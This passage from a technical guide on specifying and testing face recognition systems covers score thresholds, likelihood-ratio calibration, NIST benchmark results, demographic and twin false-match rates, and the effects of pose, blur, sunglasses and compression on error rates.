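Score scales differ between developers, and often between versions of one product. In Grother's comparison of two photographs of John Lennon, the NEC algorithm gave a higher score than the Paravision algorithm. But about 1 in 500 comparisons of strangers would reach NEC's score, and fewer than 1 in 2 million would reach Paravision's, so Paravision's lower score is much stronger evidence of a match.

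Two algorithms that both use cosine similarity still need separate thresholds. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) sets one for each network it tests. It also counts a score exactly equal to the threshold as a non-match, while NIST counts it as a match. The difference matters for products that round their scores, so a specification should state which rule applies.

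A threshold may also fail when the images change but the software does not. Apila tested one small network, EdgeFace, on two collections of computer-generated faces. An FMR of 0.1 percent required a threshold of 0.492 on the first collection and 0.640 on the second. Applying the first threshold to the second collection gave an FMR of 2.39 percent, about 24 times the target. The second threshold was too strict for real photographs with varied lighting and expressions, where it missed 28 percent of mated pairs. The second collection's threshold for an FMR of 0.001 percent missed 68 percent of them.

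Some transfers worked well. At the threshold of 0.492, the system missed none of 3,652 mated pairs of real portraits taken under controlled conditions, and the FMR was 0.0007 percent. Apila concludes that generated faces are useful for setting an initial threshold, but that the owner should check it on real images from the intended use. The study tested only one network, and it paired strangers at random, which understates the FMR.

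Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that a face of only 32 × 24 pixels can get a high score against a stranger, and that the FMR at a fixed threshold rises as the head turns. An owner who changes the camera therefore can't assume that the old threshold will only cause more misses. The same applies to a threshold copied from another paper, which some research on attacks uses.

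### Why a score is not a probability

Developers train networks to place images of the same person closer together than images of different people. This training does not tie any particular distance to a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of a match.

The probability that a given score indicates a correct match also depends on how often the system compares two images of the same person. At a phone's lock screen, most comparisons are of the owner, while at a stadium almost none are of people on the watchlist. The same score from the same software is therefore more likely to indicate a correct match on the phone.

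The same score can indicate a different chance of a match for different faces. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, explain that a network may represent faces less reliably when they belong to groups that were rare in its training data. With one network, a standard conversion from scores to probabilities overestimated the chance of a match for pairs of Asian faces and underestimated it for pairs of white faces.

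### From one comparison to a whole gallery

For a search, the owner has to choose a threshold for N comparisons at once. Suppose the person in the probe is not in the gallery. Each comparison has a probability of 1 − FMR of correctly scoring below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N do so is (1 − FMR)^N. The search returns a false match in every other case, which gives the formula used earlier for the casino:

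FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

To keep the FPIR below a limit, the owner needs an FMR of about that limit divided by the gallery size, N. If the gallery grows tenfold, the FMR has to fall to a tenth of its previous value, which usually means a higher threshold and more misses.

The formula fails for algorithms that do not make N separate comparisons. Some adjust each score based on the other scores in the search. In an example from NIST, this raises the best candidate's score from 9.81 to 10 and lowers the runner-up's from 6.626 to 5.026. Enrolling a new person can then change everyone else's score. Other algorithms link the templates in a graph and compare the probe with only some of them. NIST advises testing such algorithms directly on searches, because one-to-one results do not predict their false alerts.

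The formula also fails if the FMR differs between people. For a probe from group i, the calculation needs a separate term for each group in the gallery:

FPIR_i = 1 − (1 − FMR_i1)^n1 × (1 − FMR_i2)^n2 × …

Here n1 is the number of gallery entries from group 1, and FMR_i1 is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group 1. NIST describes a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between women and men. A woman who is not in the gallery has an 18 percent chance of a false match, and a man has a 0.8 percent chance. Women make up a fifth of the gallery but receive about 96 percent of the false matches if the system searches for equal numbers of women and men.

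Differences between individuals have a similar effect. Suppose that 1 passer-by in 100 has an FMR of 1 in 10,000 against a gallery of 10,000 people, and that the others never match anyone. The average FMR is one in a million, so the simple formula gives an FPIR of 1 percent. The true FPIR is 0.63 percent, but all the false alerts fall on the same few people, who have a 63 percent chance of triggering one each time they walk past.

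### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a city's cameras search for 10,000 people, at an FMR of one in a million. If the simple formula holds, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 = 0.00995, or about 1 percent.

If 100,000 people walk past in a day and 20 of them are on the watchlist, the other 99,980 produce about 995 false alerts. If the system catches 18 of the 20, there are about 1,013 alerts, of which 1.8 percent are correct. An officer who acts on alerts without checking them will be wrong about 98 percent of the time, despite the system's 90 percent detection rate and very low FMR, because so few people in the crowd are on the watchlist.

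Now suppose the owner raises the threshold until the FPIR is 1 in 10,000, which gives about 10 false alerts a day. If the system still catches 18 of the 20 listed people, 64 percent of alerts are correct. But a higher threshold usually lowers the hit rate. If the system catches only 9 of them, 47 percent of alerts are correct, and it misses the other 11.

An owner may instead start from the number of alerts that staff can check, which NIST mentions as another basis for setting a threshold. If staff can check 50 false alerts a day, the FPIR must be no higher than 0.05 percent. With 10,000 people enrolled, that requires an FMR of 1 in 20 million. With 1,000 enrolled, it requires only 1 in 2 million, so removing names from the watchlist can reduce false alerts as much as buying a better algorithm.

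Using more than the best score may also help. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal et al., 2025) examines where a search ranks the top candidate's other photographs. If the candidate is the person in the probe, those photographs should also rank near the top. A chance resemblance, such as a similar beard or expression, is less likely to extend to all of them. The method uses a small trained network to predict whether the person is in the gallery from the ranks of three additional photographs. It works less well with older face recognition algorithms and requires at least four photographs of each candidate.

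The result also depends on what share of searches are for people who are in the gallery. For good-quality probes of white women, when the top two results were photographs of the same person, that person was the right one about 85 percent of the time. But the researchers ran each search twice, once with the woman in the gallery and once without her. If only 1 percent of searches were for women in the gallery, that person would be the right one only about 5 percent of the time.

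### Likelihood ratios

A threshold treats a score just above it in the same way as a score far above it. A likelihood ratio (LR) keeps the difference by stating how strongly a score supports a match:

LR(s) = probability of score s if the images show the same person / probability of score s if they show different people.

A likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times as probable if the images show the same person as if they show different people. For continuous scores, the LR is a ratio of probability densities. Multiplying the LR by the odds before the comparison that the images show the same person gives the odds after it. Suppose a security camera image could equally well show any of 10,001 people, one of whom is the suspect. With an LR of 1,000, the odds that it shows the suspect rise from 1 to 10,000 to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. If there were only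 11 possible people, the same LR would give a probability of about 99 percent. A forensic examiner can therefore report the LR and leave the court to combine it with the other evidence.

One common way to convert scores to LRs is logistic regression. The examiner fits a curve to the scores of pairs whose identity is known, and corrects for the proportion of mated pairs among them. The result has the form

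ln LR = a + b × s.

For example, if a is −9 and b is 30, a score of 0.30 gives an LR of 1, which favours neither explanation, and a score of 0.53 gives an LR of about 1,000.

The LRs are **calibrated** if an LR of any value x occurs x times as often among mated comparisons as among non-mated ones. LRs of at least 1,000 are then at least 1,000 times as common among mated comparisons as among non-mated ones, so at most 1 in 1,000 non-mated comparisons can have one. A test can check this. If 500 out of 100,000 independent non-mated comparisons have an LR of at least 1,000, the system's LRs are not calibrated.

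The standard summary measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over mated pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over non-mated pairs].

A perfect system scores 0, and a system that always reports an LR of 1 scores 1. An LR of 1,000 adds 0.0014 to the first sum if the pair is mated, but almost 10 to the second if it is not, so confident errors raise the score sharply.

A high Cllr can mean that the scores don't separate people well or that the conversion to LRs is wrong. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) describes how to tell which. The tester replaces the LRs with the best-calibrated values that keep the scores in the same order, then recalculates Cllr. The new Cllr measures poor separation, and the drop from the original measures poor calibration. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood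 Aitchison simplex* (2025) warns against judging a system by either part alone. For example, a system that always reports an LR of 1 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate people at all.

The test images matter here, as they do for thresholds. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), which applies the same methods to texts, recommends validation data as close as possible to the conditions of the case. Good average results can also hide errors for particular groups, as *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* found when one calibration was used for everyone.

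A border gate still has to open or stay shut, so it needs a threshold even if it calculates LRs. The cost formula supplies one. Accepting a traveller is cheaper than rejecting them if

LR > (π × c_FM) / ((1 − π) × c_FNM).

With the costs in the table above, the gate should open at an LR above 20 if one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, and above about 1,050 if one in 20 is. If the LRs are calibrated for the images and people at the gate, the owner can reset the threshold when the costs or the proportion of impostors change, without measuring the error rates again.

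### One threshold or several

At a single threshold, the FMR in Grother's results was about 15 times higher for young men born in Ghana than for those born in Poland. Separate thresholds could give both groups the same FMR, but the men born in Ghana would then need higher scores to pass. More of them would be wrongly turned away at the gate, so equalising the FMR can make false rejection rates less equal.

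The gains in overall accuracy from group-specific thresholds are uncertain. Brown and Russell compared several methods at an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000. On RFW, a benchmark with four ethnic groups, these thresholds reduced the FNMR of one network from 29.2 to 25.9 percent. On another benchmark, BFW, they reduced it only from 12.7 to 12.6 percent.

Group-specific thresholds also require the system to know each person's group when it makes the decision. A passport records sex and age but not ethnicity, and a street camera has none of this information. NIST notes that a system usually cannot adjust to the person in the probe. Software could guess the person's group, but it would sometimes be wrong, and many people have ancestors from several groups. An impostor might also try to look like a member of the group with the lowest threshold. A watchlist owner could avoid some of these problems by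 setting a threshold for each enrolled person, but would still have to classify everyone on the list.

The law is another obstacle. EU data protection law restricts the use of data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, and the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, with exceptions that include some law enforcement uses. In the United States, courts apply their strictest test to government decisions that classify people by race. An agency that required higher scores from travellers of one origin would have to defend doing so, even if it aimed to equalise false matches. A single threshold can raise legal problems too, because many countries' discrimination laws cover uniform rules that put one group at a disadvantage.

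Brown and Russell propose a method that needs no group labels. It estimates the probability of a match from the similarity score and the midpoint between the two vectors, so the same score can lead to different decisions in different regions of the space. On RFW, one version reduced the FNMR of one network from 29.2 to 27.6 percent but raised another's from 50.4 to 53.4 percent. The method is promising, but an owner would have to test it with the algorithm they intend to use.

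Thresholds that depend on image quality are easier to justify, because the system can measure quality without classifying people. They are useful when image quality varies widely, because the study of rank-one matches found that the best threshold varies with quality. But if bad images get a lower threshold, an attacker may deliberately supply one. Quality can also differ between groups, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or is at the wrong height for tall people. For a cooperative user at a gate, taking another photograph is simpler and safer than lowering the threshold.

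The test has to use the same threshold rule as the system. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) criticises studies that give each group the threshold at which its own accuracy is highest, because this makes systems that use a single threshold look fairer than they are. The paper follows ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for measuring differences in performance between groups, which recommends applying one threshold to all groups.

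NIST advises setting that threshold for the group with the most false positives. If the FMR limit were 1 in 33,000, the threshold would have to rise until men born in Ghana met that limit. If the FMR for men born in Poland fell in the same proportion, it would then be about 1 in 500,000. Every group would meet the limit without the gate having to classify anyone, but the gate would turn away genuine users in every group more often. If the resulting FNMR exceeds its own limit, the system fails the specification, and the owner needs a better algorithm or better images.

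## Benchmarks on millions of stored photographs

Few owners can collect millions of labelled photographs, so most public evidence about very low error rates comes from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). It tests verification and search separately, and developers from any country can enter for free. NIST began the current series in 2017, when it was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test.

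### How NIST runs the test

A developer sends NIST compiled software, which NIST runs as a black box on photographs the developer never sees. The developer therefore cannot train on these photographs, as it could on those in a public benchmark such as *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, but it may have trained on other photographs of the same people. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the main set for search, which holds 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people.

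For verification, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give a chosen FMR and reports the FNMR at that threshold. For searches with a threshold, it fixes the FPIR and reports the FNIR. The first verification test, in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (2017), made on the order of 10 billion non-mated comparisons of visa photographs, but only about 10,000 mated ones. The rule of three would put the lowest measurable FMR at 3 in 10 billion, but Grother and colleagues stopped at a somewhat higher rate because many of the comparisons shared an image.

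If an algorithm cannot make a template from a photograph, NIST gives every comparison with that photograph a low score. A developer therefore cannot lower its algorithm's FNMR by rejecting poor images.

NIST publishes error rates from its evaluation but sets no pass mark, so the buyer has to decide whether the rates are low enough. Grother describes the evaluation as a measure of absolute and relative performance, not a certification. The FIDO Alliance, by contrast, certifies products against limits.

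In 2021, NIST also simulated the use of face recognition to identify passengers as they board a plane. US legislation implies a 3 percent limit on misses for this use. Biometric Update's *NIST testing suggests best face biometrics algorithms for flight boarding already meet* reports that nearly all developers met the limit on average, and at least 18 had algorithms that recognised 99.5 percent of travellers. Some algorithms appeared to fall short for particular demographic groups, and only some developers met the limit with larger galleries. This simulation is closer to a test of a specification than the general benchmark, because it covers one defined use and its results can be compared with a limit.

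### Why one algorithm has several error rates

NIST reports a separate result for each combination of image types. In the "visa-border" category, for example, the probe is a photograph from a border crossing and the gallery holds photographs from visa applications. NIST's *recognito_002*, a report card for an algorithm that Recognito submitted in November 2023, shows how much the results vary by category. In every row below, the gallery holds photographs of 1.6 million people.

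| Category | Right person not ranked first (no threshold) | Missed at an FPIR of 0.1% | Lowest miss rate of any algorithm at that FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal mugshot | 0.09% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Mugshot, webcam probe | 0.61% | 0.84% | 0.72% |
| Mugshot, profile probe | 6.01% | 14.51% | 6.34% |
| Visa-border | 0.07% | 0.29% | 0.10% |
| Visa-kiosk | 4.05% | 6.40% | 5.17% |

With a threshold, the algorithm missed 0.13 percent of people in frontal mugshots and 14.51 percent in profile, a rate 112 times as high. A supplier could truthfully advertise either figure for the same software.

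The photographs differ mainly in how much control the photographer had. Staff take visa photographs during an interview, with dedicated lighting and the applicant facing the camera. At an immigration lane, an attendant quickly points a webcam at the traveller. The head may be tilted, a bright background may leave the face too dark, and part of the face may be cut off. In one such set that NIST used, the eyes were on average 38 pixels apart, compared with a median of 104 pixels in the mugshots of the 2017 test. The kiosk photographs come from machines for registered travellers and are probably worse because nobody aims the camera.

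Which category of photograph is harder also depends on whether a threshold is applied. Without one, Recognito's algorithm did slightly better on visa-border photographs than on frontal mugshots, but with one it missed more than twice as many people in the visa-border photographs as in the mugshots. The right person only has to score higher than everyone else in the gallery to be ranked first, and a poor photograph can lower that score below a threshold without putting anyone else ahead.

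### Results in 2026

NIST's default FMR for verification is one in a million. The March 2026 update included more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. On pairs of border photographs, the algorithm in 112th place had an FNMR of 1.08 percent. The most accurate algorithms included ones from QazSmartVision, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics.

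In 2017, the best algorithm had an FNMR of 3.3 percent at the same FMR, on pairs of visa photographs. More than 100 algorithms now miss at most about a third as many people as the best did then, even though border photographs are generally worse. On mugshots, at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the lowest FNMR fell from 1.7 percent in 2017 to about 0.2 percent in early 2022.

For search, NEC (2026) reports an error rate of 0.06 percent with a gallery of 12 million people, based on NIST's results of 13 February 2026, but does not give the FPIR. In February 2024, NIST's leaderboard used an FPIR of 0.3 percent, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. If NIST still uses that setting, 10,000 searches for enrolled people produce about 6 misses, and 10,000 searches for people outside the gallery produce about 30 false positives. By the simple formula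 for searches, an FPIR of 0.3 percent with 12 million people requires an FMR of about 1 in 4 billion.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had ranked first in the same category. The company gave no error rate, but if the test had not changed, its miss rate should be no higher than NEC's.

The leading error rate on 12 million mugshots fell by almost half between early 2023 and April 2025. In early 2023, Idemia's algorithm found the right person in 99.88 percent of searches, an error rate of 0.12 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. By April 2025, NEC's error rate was 0.07 percent, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

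At rates this low, mistakes in the test data can cause a noticeable share of the errors. NIST (2021) removed mugshot images that should not have been in the test, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell, although the software had not changed. Small differences between years may therefore reflect corrections to the data as well as better algorithms.

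### When a search succeeds

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed the remaining errors largely to ageing, injury and poor images. For at least 5 percent of images, the scores were too weak to identify the person without human review. The 2020 edition rejected the claim that recognising faces in frontal photographs was a solved problem.

By June 2026, Grother was willing to say that a search succeeds "100% of the time" under the conditions listed at the start, which include a recent leading algorithm, a gallery photograph that is not too old and a probe with limited quality problems. He also makes an exception for covered faces, and lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury as the remaining sources of error.

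Grother also repeated the search for his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people, this time with ten current algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, even when the probe showed his head turned 90 degrees rather than 60. Harder photographs still caused failures. In one case only one algorithm found him, at rank 15, and in another he was not among the top 50. This demonstration shows what the algorithms can do, but an error rate cannot be estimated from photographs of one man.

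No test could refute Grother's statement as it stands, because anyone could blame a miss on the photograph being too old or too blurred. A buyer can turn the statement into a specification by setting numerical limits on age and blur, such as a maximum age of ten years, and by allowing a small error rate instead of none.

### Ageing

Faces change over time, and teenagers' faces change fastest. The similarity score for two photographs of the same person therefore tends to fall as the time between them grows. For mugshots taken up to 18 years apart, some scores eventually drop below typical thresholds.

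Grother reports an experiment with photographs of people entering the United States by air. The gallery held 1.6 million people, balanced by sex and age group. NIST ran 3.8 million searches with photographs taken 10 to 15 years after enrolment. A February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5 percent of females and 22.3 percent of males who had enrolled as young teenagers and were searched for ten years later. Accuracy was highest for people aged 30 to 60. Men were easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years. Some algorithms did much better than others, so these rates don't apply to every product.

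The threshold matters here too. NIST's report card for Recognito's algorithm covers border photographs with the same gaps in time. When the search only had to rank the right person first, the algorithm missed fewer than one in ten people who had enrolled at ages 12 to 15 and were searched for ten years later. At a threshold that gave men aged 30 to 45 an FPIR of 0.1 percent, it missed more than three quarters of that younger group. Among people who had enrolled at ages 30 to 45, it missed fewer than 2 percent without a threshold. With the threshold, it missed more than 20 percent of the men and more than 40 percent of the women.

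Detectives who review a ranked list may therefore find someone from an old photograph even when an automatic watchlist would miss that person. A specification for a watchlist should limit the age of the enrolled photographs, with a shorter limit for people enrolled as teenagers. The owner can also replace photographs as people age, though this is easier for passport holders than for people the police are looking for.

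### Twins

Ageing mostly causes misses, whereas twins cause false matches. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, tested the verification algorithms developers had submitted to NIST on 5,938 photographs of 698 pairs of twins. Most of the pairs came from Twins Days festivals between 2010 and 2018, where researchers from West Virginia University took high-quality portraits and recorded whether the twins were identical or fraternal. The other 152 pairs came from travel and immigration records. The twins in each of these pairs were the same sex, but the records did not show which pairs were identical.

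The researchers set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on mugshots of different people of the same sex. They then compared each twin's photographs with the other twin's. The table shows the range for five algorithms that had done well on mugshots.

| People compared | FMR |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex (used to set the threshold) | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9–16.2% |
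| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3–84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |

These algorithms told only a few identical twins apart, some of whom had different face shapes or were wearing hats. Older twins tended to get lower scores than younger ones, but usually still matched. A handful of other algorithms had low false match rates for identical twins, but they also failed to match two photographs of the same twin.

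A stricter threshold does not solve the problem, because identical twins score almost as high as two photographs of the same person. A threshold strict enough to separate them would also reject far too many genuine users. Algorithms that did better on mugshots were no better at separating twins of the same sex.

The study has weaknesses. NIST discarded many images because the records were missing or inconsistent, for example when one twin was listed as fraternal and the other as identical. Some people had received a new identifier in a later year, so correct matches between their photographs looked like false ones. This affected the comparisons of unrelated people at the festivals but not the main result. The effect of such errors is also far too small to explain an FMR above 99 percent.

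Grother estimates that 0.7 percent of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4 percent are fraternal twins. The figure for identical twins is higher than the 0.4 percent of births given earlier. About 58 percent of fraternal pairs are of the same sex, so about 2 percent of people have an identical or same-sex fraternal twin whom a face recognition system would probably accept in their place.

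Hanaoka and colleagues suggest using skin texture, such as pore patterns, to tell twins apart. They mention a patented method from 2004 that could do this with portraits that had at least 120 pixels between the eyes. The festival portraits had far more, but many networks shrink the image first, which removes the detail. Until a system passes a test with twins, a specification that excludes them from the FMR limit should also state what happens when one twin claims to be the other. A bank, for example, could also require a password.

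### What the buyer still has to test

A NIST result is evidence of an algorithm's error rates on one type of photograph at one setting. The buyer's system also includes a camera, a location and often a person who reviews the results. Grother notes that research has concentrated on the algorithm, and warns buyers that algorithms vary in accuracy.

NIST tests with existing photographs, so its results do not include travellers who walk past the camera too quickly or stand outside its view. A buyer who installs cameras in a dark corridor cannot use the error rate for visa photographs to predict how the system will perform there. The border categories are closer to those conditions, but an attendant at an immigration lane can ask a traveller to look at the camera, while a shop's customers may not know that it is there.

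The people also differ. In the 2017 test, the mugshots showed only adults from the United States, and the visa photographs came from more than 100 countries in very unequal numbers. NIST publishes tables by sex, age and place of birth, which help a buyer with a different population. However, the tables do not cover every group or show how the buyer's own cameras photograph people in each group.

NIST can also choose a threshold after seeing the non-mated scores from the test, while a buyer has to choose one before the first visitors arrive. NIST's result therefore shows what the algorithm could achieve with the right threshold, which may not be the one the buyer has chosen.

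When a search returns a ranked list, NIST measures whether the right person is on it. It does not measure whether a detective picks that person, or picks someone else when the right person is absent. Grother lists the reviewer's training, aptitude, fatigue and available time among the things that affect the outcome. Resistance to attacks also needs separate tests, and NIST runs some of them, including tests of software that detects morphs, in another programme.

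### A vendor's rank and the installed version

Vendors can usually find a category in which they rank well. NEC came first in four of the eight main search categories in February 2026, and ROC (2025), an American developer, advertised itself as the "#1 Western Vendor" for investigative search. A rank also doesn't show how large the differences are. Recognito's algorithm was third on frontal mugshots, with only two more misses per 10,000 searches than the leader, and 13th on visa-border photographs, with 19 more per 10,000 than the leader there.

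A vendor's rank applies to the version of its algorithm that it sent to NIST. Hanaoka and colleagues describe the algorithms in their study as prototypes that were not available for commercial use. A police force may still be running software it bought years ago from the vendor that now leads the table.

Versions of the same vendor's algorithm can differ greatly in accuracy. IDEMIA Public Security says its 2026 algorithm made over 40 percent fewer errors on visa-border photographs than its 2025 submission. NIST found in 2020 that one version of NEC's algorithm missed about twenty times as many people as another. The identity company Entrust rose from 289th to 178th place in one verification category with a new version of its Onfido algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

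The current table may not include the installed version. NIST (2020) described a policy of listing only two algorithms per developer in the verification report, so older ones drop out as new ones arrive. Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a risk and advises owners to require regular updates in their contracts. The specification should name the exact version, and the supplier should show that it is the one NIST tested. After an update, the owner must reset the threshold and repeat the local tests, because the new version may use a different score scale.

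## Tests that change the image: pose, light, resolution and covering

NIST's kiosk photographs cause more misses than its visa photographs, but the two sets differ in light, head angle and sharpness, so a buyer can't tell from the results whether a better lamp would help. Controlled tests isolate the effect of each condition by changing one at a time and keeping the person the same.

### One condition at a time

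The tester starts with mated and non-mated pairs of good photographs and alters one condition by a measured amount, for example by adding blur. The system compares the pairs at its usual threshold, and the tester records both error rates. Repeating this at several strengths gives a curve for each error rate. The system meets its specification up to the strength at which either error rate first exceeds its limit.

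The figures below are invented. The limits are an FNMR of 2 percent and an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

| Head turned by | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5% | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| 10° | 0.7% | 0.7 in 10,000 |
| 20° | 1.1% | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| 30° | 2.4% | 2.5 in 10,000 |

The system meets both limits at 10 degrees. At 20 degrees it still recognises enough genuine users but accepts too many strangers. A tester who plotted only the misses would not notice the false accepts.

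These tests take their method from visual psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception changes as an image changes in small steps. Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018) applied it to face recognition in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*. They mention the launch of Apple's Face ID in 2017, when the phone failed to recognise the presenter on stage. Some observers suspected the harsh spotlight, while Apple said too many other people had tried to unlock the phone beforehand. A controlled test of lighting could have shown whether the spotlight was a plausible cause.

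Webster and colleagues removed anyone whom an algorithm already confused with others or failed to match. They altered photographs of the remaining people in nine ways, including blur, noise, covering and contrast, at 200 strengths each. For each change, they plotted the share of people the algorithm still matched at each strength. Two of the five algorithms were versions of the same Google design, which scored 99.2 and 92.9 percent on *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. The lower-scoring version withstood the changes better. In a separate test with computer-generated faces, three of the algorithms matched far fewer faces when the eyes were closed.

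These algorithms are now old, but the experiment shows that a high benchmark score does not guarantee robustness. Removing the people who are difficult to recognize makes the effect of each change easier to see, because every curve starts at 100 percent. A test of whether a system meets its specification has to include those people, because they will use the system too.

### The capture envelope

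These tests vary the conditions that make up the capture envelope. Grother lists pose, light, expression, resolution, blur, covering, closed eyes, compression and distortion. His example tolerances for the head are 8 degrees of roll (tilting towards a shoulder), 5 degrees of yaw (turning left or right) and 5 degrees of pitch (nodding), in either direction.

Those tolerances suit a posed portrait, but algorithms can work at wider angles. Current ones found Grother among 12 million people when his head was turned 90 degrees. A street camera needs a wider range, and its owner needs evidence that both error rates stay within their limits across that range.

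A specification should state a limit for each condition in a form that someone can measure:

| Condition | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Pose | Roll within 8°, yaw and pitch within 5° |
| Light | Brightness of the facial skin between two stated values |
| Resolution | At least 60 pixels between the eyes |
| Blur | No more than a stated amount at a stated image size |
| Covering | Clear glasses allowed, sunglasses and masks excluded |
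| Expression and eyes | Neutral expression, eyes open |
| Compression | A named file format and a minimum file size |
| Distortion | Camera at least one metre from the face |

Only the pose limits in the table come from Grother. In *Lights Camera Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) measure light by either the median brightness of the facial skin or how much brightness varies across the face. Both are more informative than the room's brightness, because a window behind a traveller can leave the face dark. The age of the enrolled photograph also needs a limit, for the reasons in the previous section.

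### Blur and small faces

Bhatta, Pangelinan and King (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, warned that search accuracy can collapse when the probe comes from a security camera and the gallery holds identity photographs. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* measured such a collapse. The researchers took good photographs of 2,123 men and either blurred the images or shrank and re-enlarged them, leaving the gallery photographs unaltered. They searched for each man once with his photographs in the gallery and once without.

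The table gives results for a gallery of 12,926 men with two photographs each. "Found" is the share of searches for enrolled men that produced a score above the threshold, and "false alerts" is the share of searches for men who were not enrolled that did the same. For each image quality, the last three columns use the threshold that made missed men and false alerts about equally common.

| Probe | Found at 0.495 | False alerts at 0.495 | Adjusted threshold | Found | False alerts |
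|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.495 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Blurred | 33.0% | 0% | 0.368 | 91.1% | 9.0% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% | 0% | 0.373 | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | 0% | 0.322 | 64.4% | 34.9% |

The drop from 18 to 14 pixels shortened the distance between the eyes by only about one pixel, but at the original threshold the system went from finding a third of the men to almost none. With a lower threshold, it found many of them again, but at 14 pixels about a third of the searches for men outside the gallery then triggered an alert. Even when the man was enrolled, the best match was often someone else. Across the galleries tested, only 66 to 84 percent of the accepted matches at this resolution were correct.

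As an alternative to a threshold, the study ran ten networks and accepted a match only if all ten ranked the same person first. At 14 pixels, this rule accepted a match for 33 percent of enrolled men and 1.6 percent of men who were not enrolled. The matches accepted for enrolled men were nearly always correct. The ten networks differed only in their random starting values, and all the men were Black, so other networks and groups may give different results.

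The effect of shrinking a face also depends on the network. Bhatta and colleagues tested their 2025 method for deciding whether a search's top candidate is the person in the probe, using both ordinary photographs and probes shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. On ordinary photographs from one collection, the method was right 93 to 98 percent of the time with each of four networks. On the small probes, accuracy with FaceNet, the oldest network, fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. It was about 70 to 72 percent with ArcFace and 90 to 94 percent with the newer AdaFace and TransFace. A resolution limit therefore has to come from testing the version the owner will install.

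### Sunglasses and masks

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, used an app to add dark sunglasses to 15,088 portraits without changing the rest of the image. With AdaFace, the sunglasses lowered the scores of mated pairs by about 2.7 standard deviations for women and 2.8 for men, but changed scores between different people much less. The portraits still looked sharp to a human viewer, but the loss was about as large as that caused by strong blur or by shrinking the face to 37 × 37 pixels.

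Sunglasses and blur together shifted the scores by 5.8 standard deviations for women and 5.1 for men, roughly the sum of the separate effects. A system may therefore meet its limits with sunglasses alone and with blur alone, but fail when a photograph has both. If the specification allows both, the tester has to combine them, preferably at the most extreme values allowed. Tian and colleagues recovered about 38 percent of the lost accuracy by adding sunglasses to the gallery photographs too, without retraining the network.

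Masks have a similar effect. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) reports the chance that a random mated pair scores higher than a random non-mated pair. For one network, SFace, this was 99.9 percent with uncovered faces, 94.0 percent with masks and 94.4 percent with sunglasses. On two other collections of masked faces it was 99.7 and 81.9 percent, so "works with masks" is too vague for a specification. The measure combines all thresholds, so it doesn't give the error rates at the one an owner would use.

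*PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) reports error counts for a system designed for masked faces. The system accepted 834 of 858 mated pairs, an FNMR of 2.8 percent, and rejected all 858 non-mated pairs. By the rule of three, zero false matches in 858 pairs shows only that the FMR is below about 1 in 290, even if the pairs are independent. The study also used the threshold that best separated the two kinds of pairs, which an owner would not know in advance.

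### Compression

Some identity documents store a face in a printed barcode with room for only about a kilobyte. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), Hurtik and Sochor, who work for the face recognition vendor Innovatrics, tested how well faces can be recognized after such heavy compression. With ordinary JPEG files of 1,024 bytes, the equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are the same) was 0.25 percent. With 512 bytes it was 33.4 percent. A test at 1,024 bytes alone would not have revealed this increase, so a tester needs measurements close to the limit on both sides.

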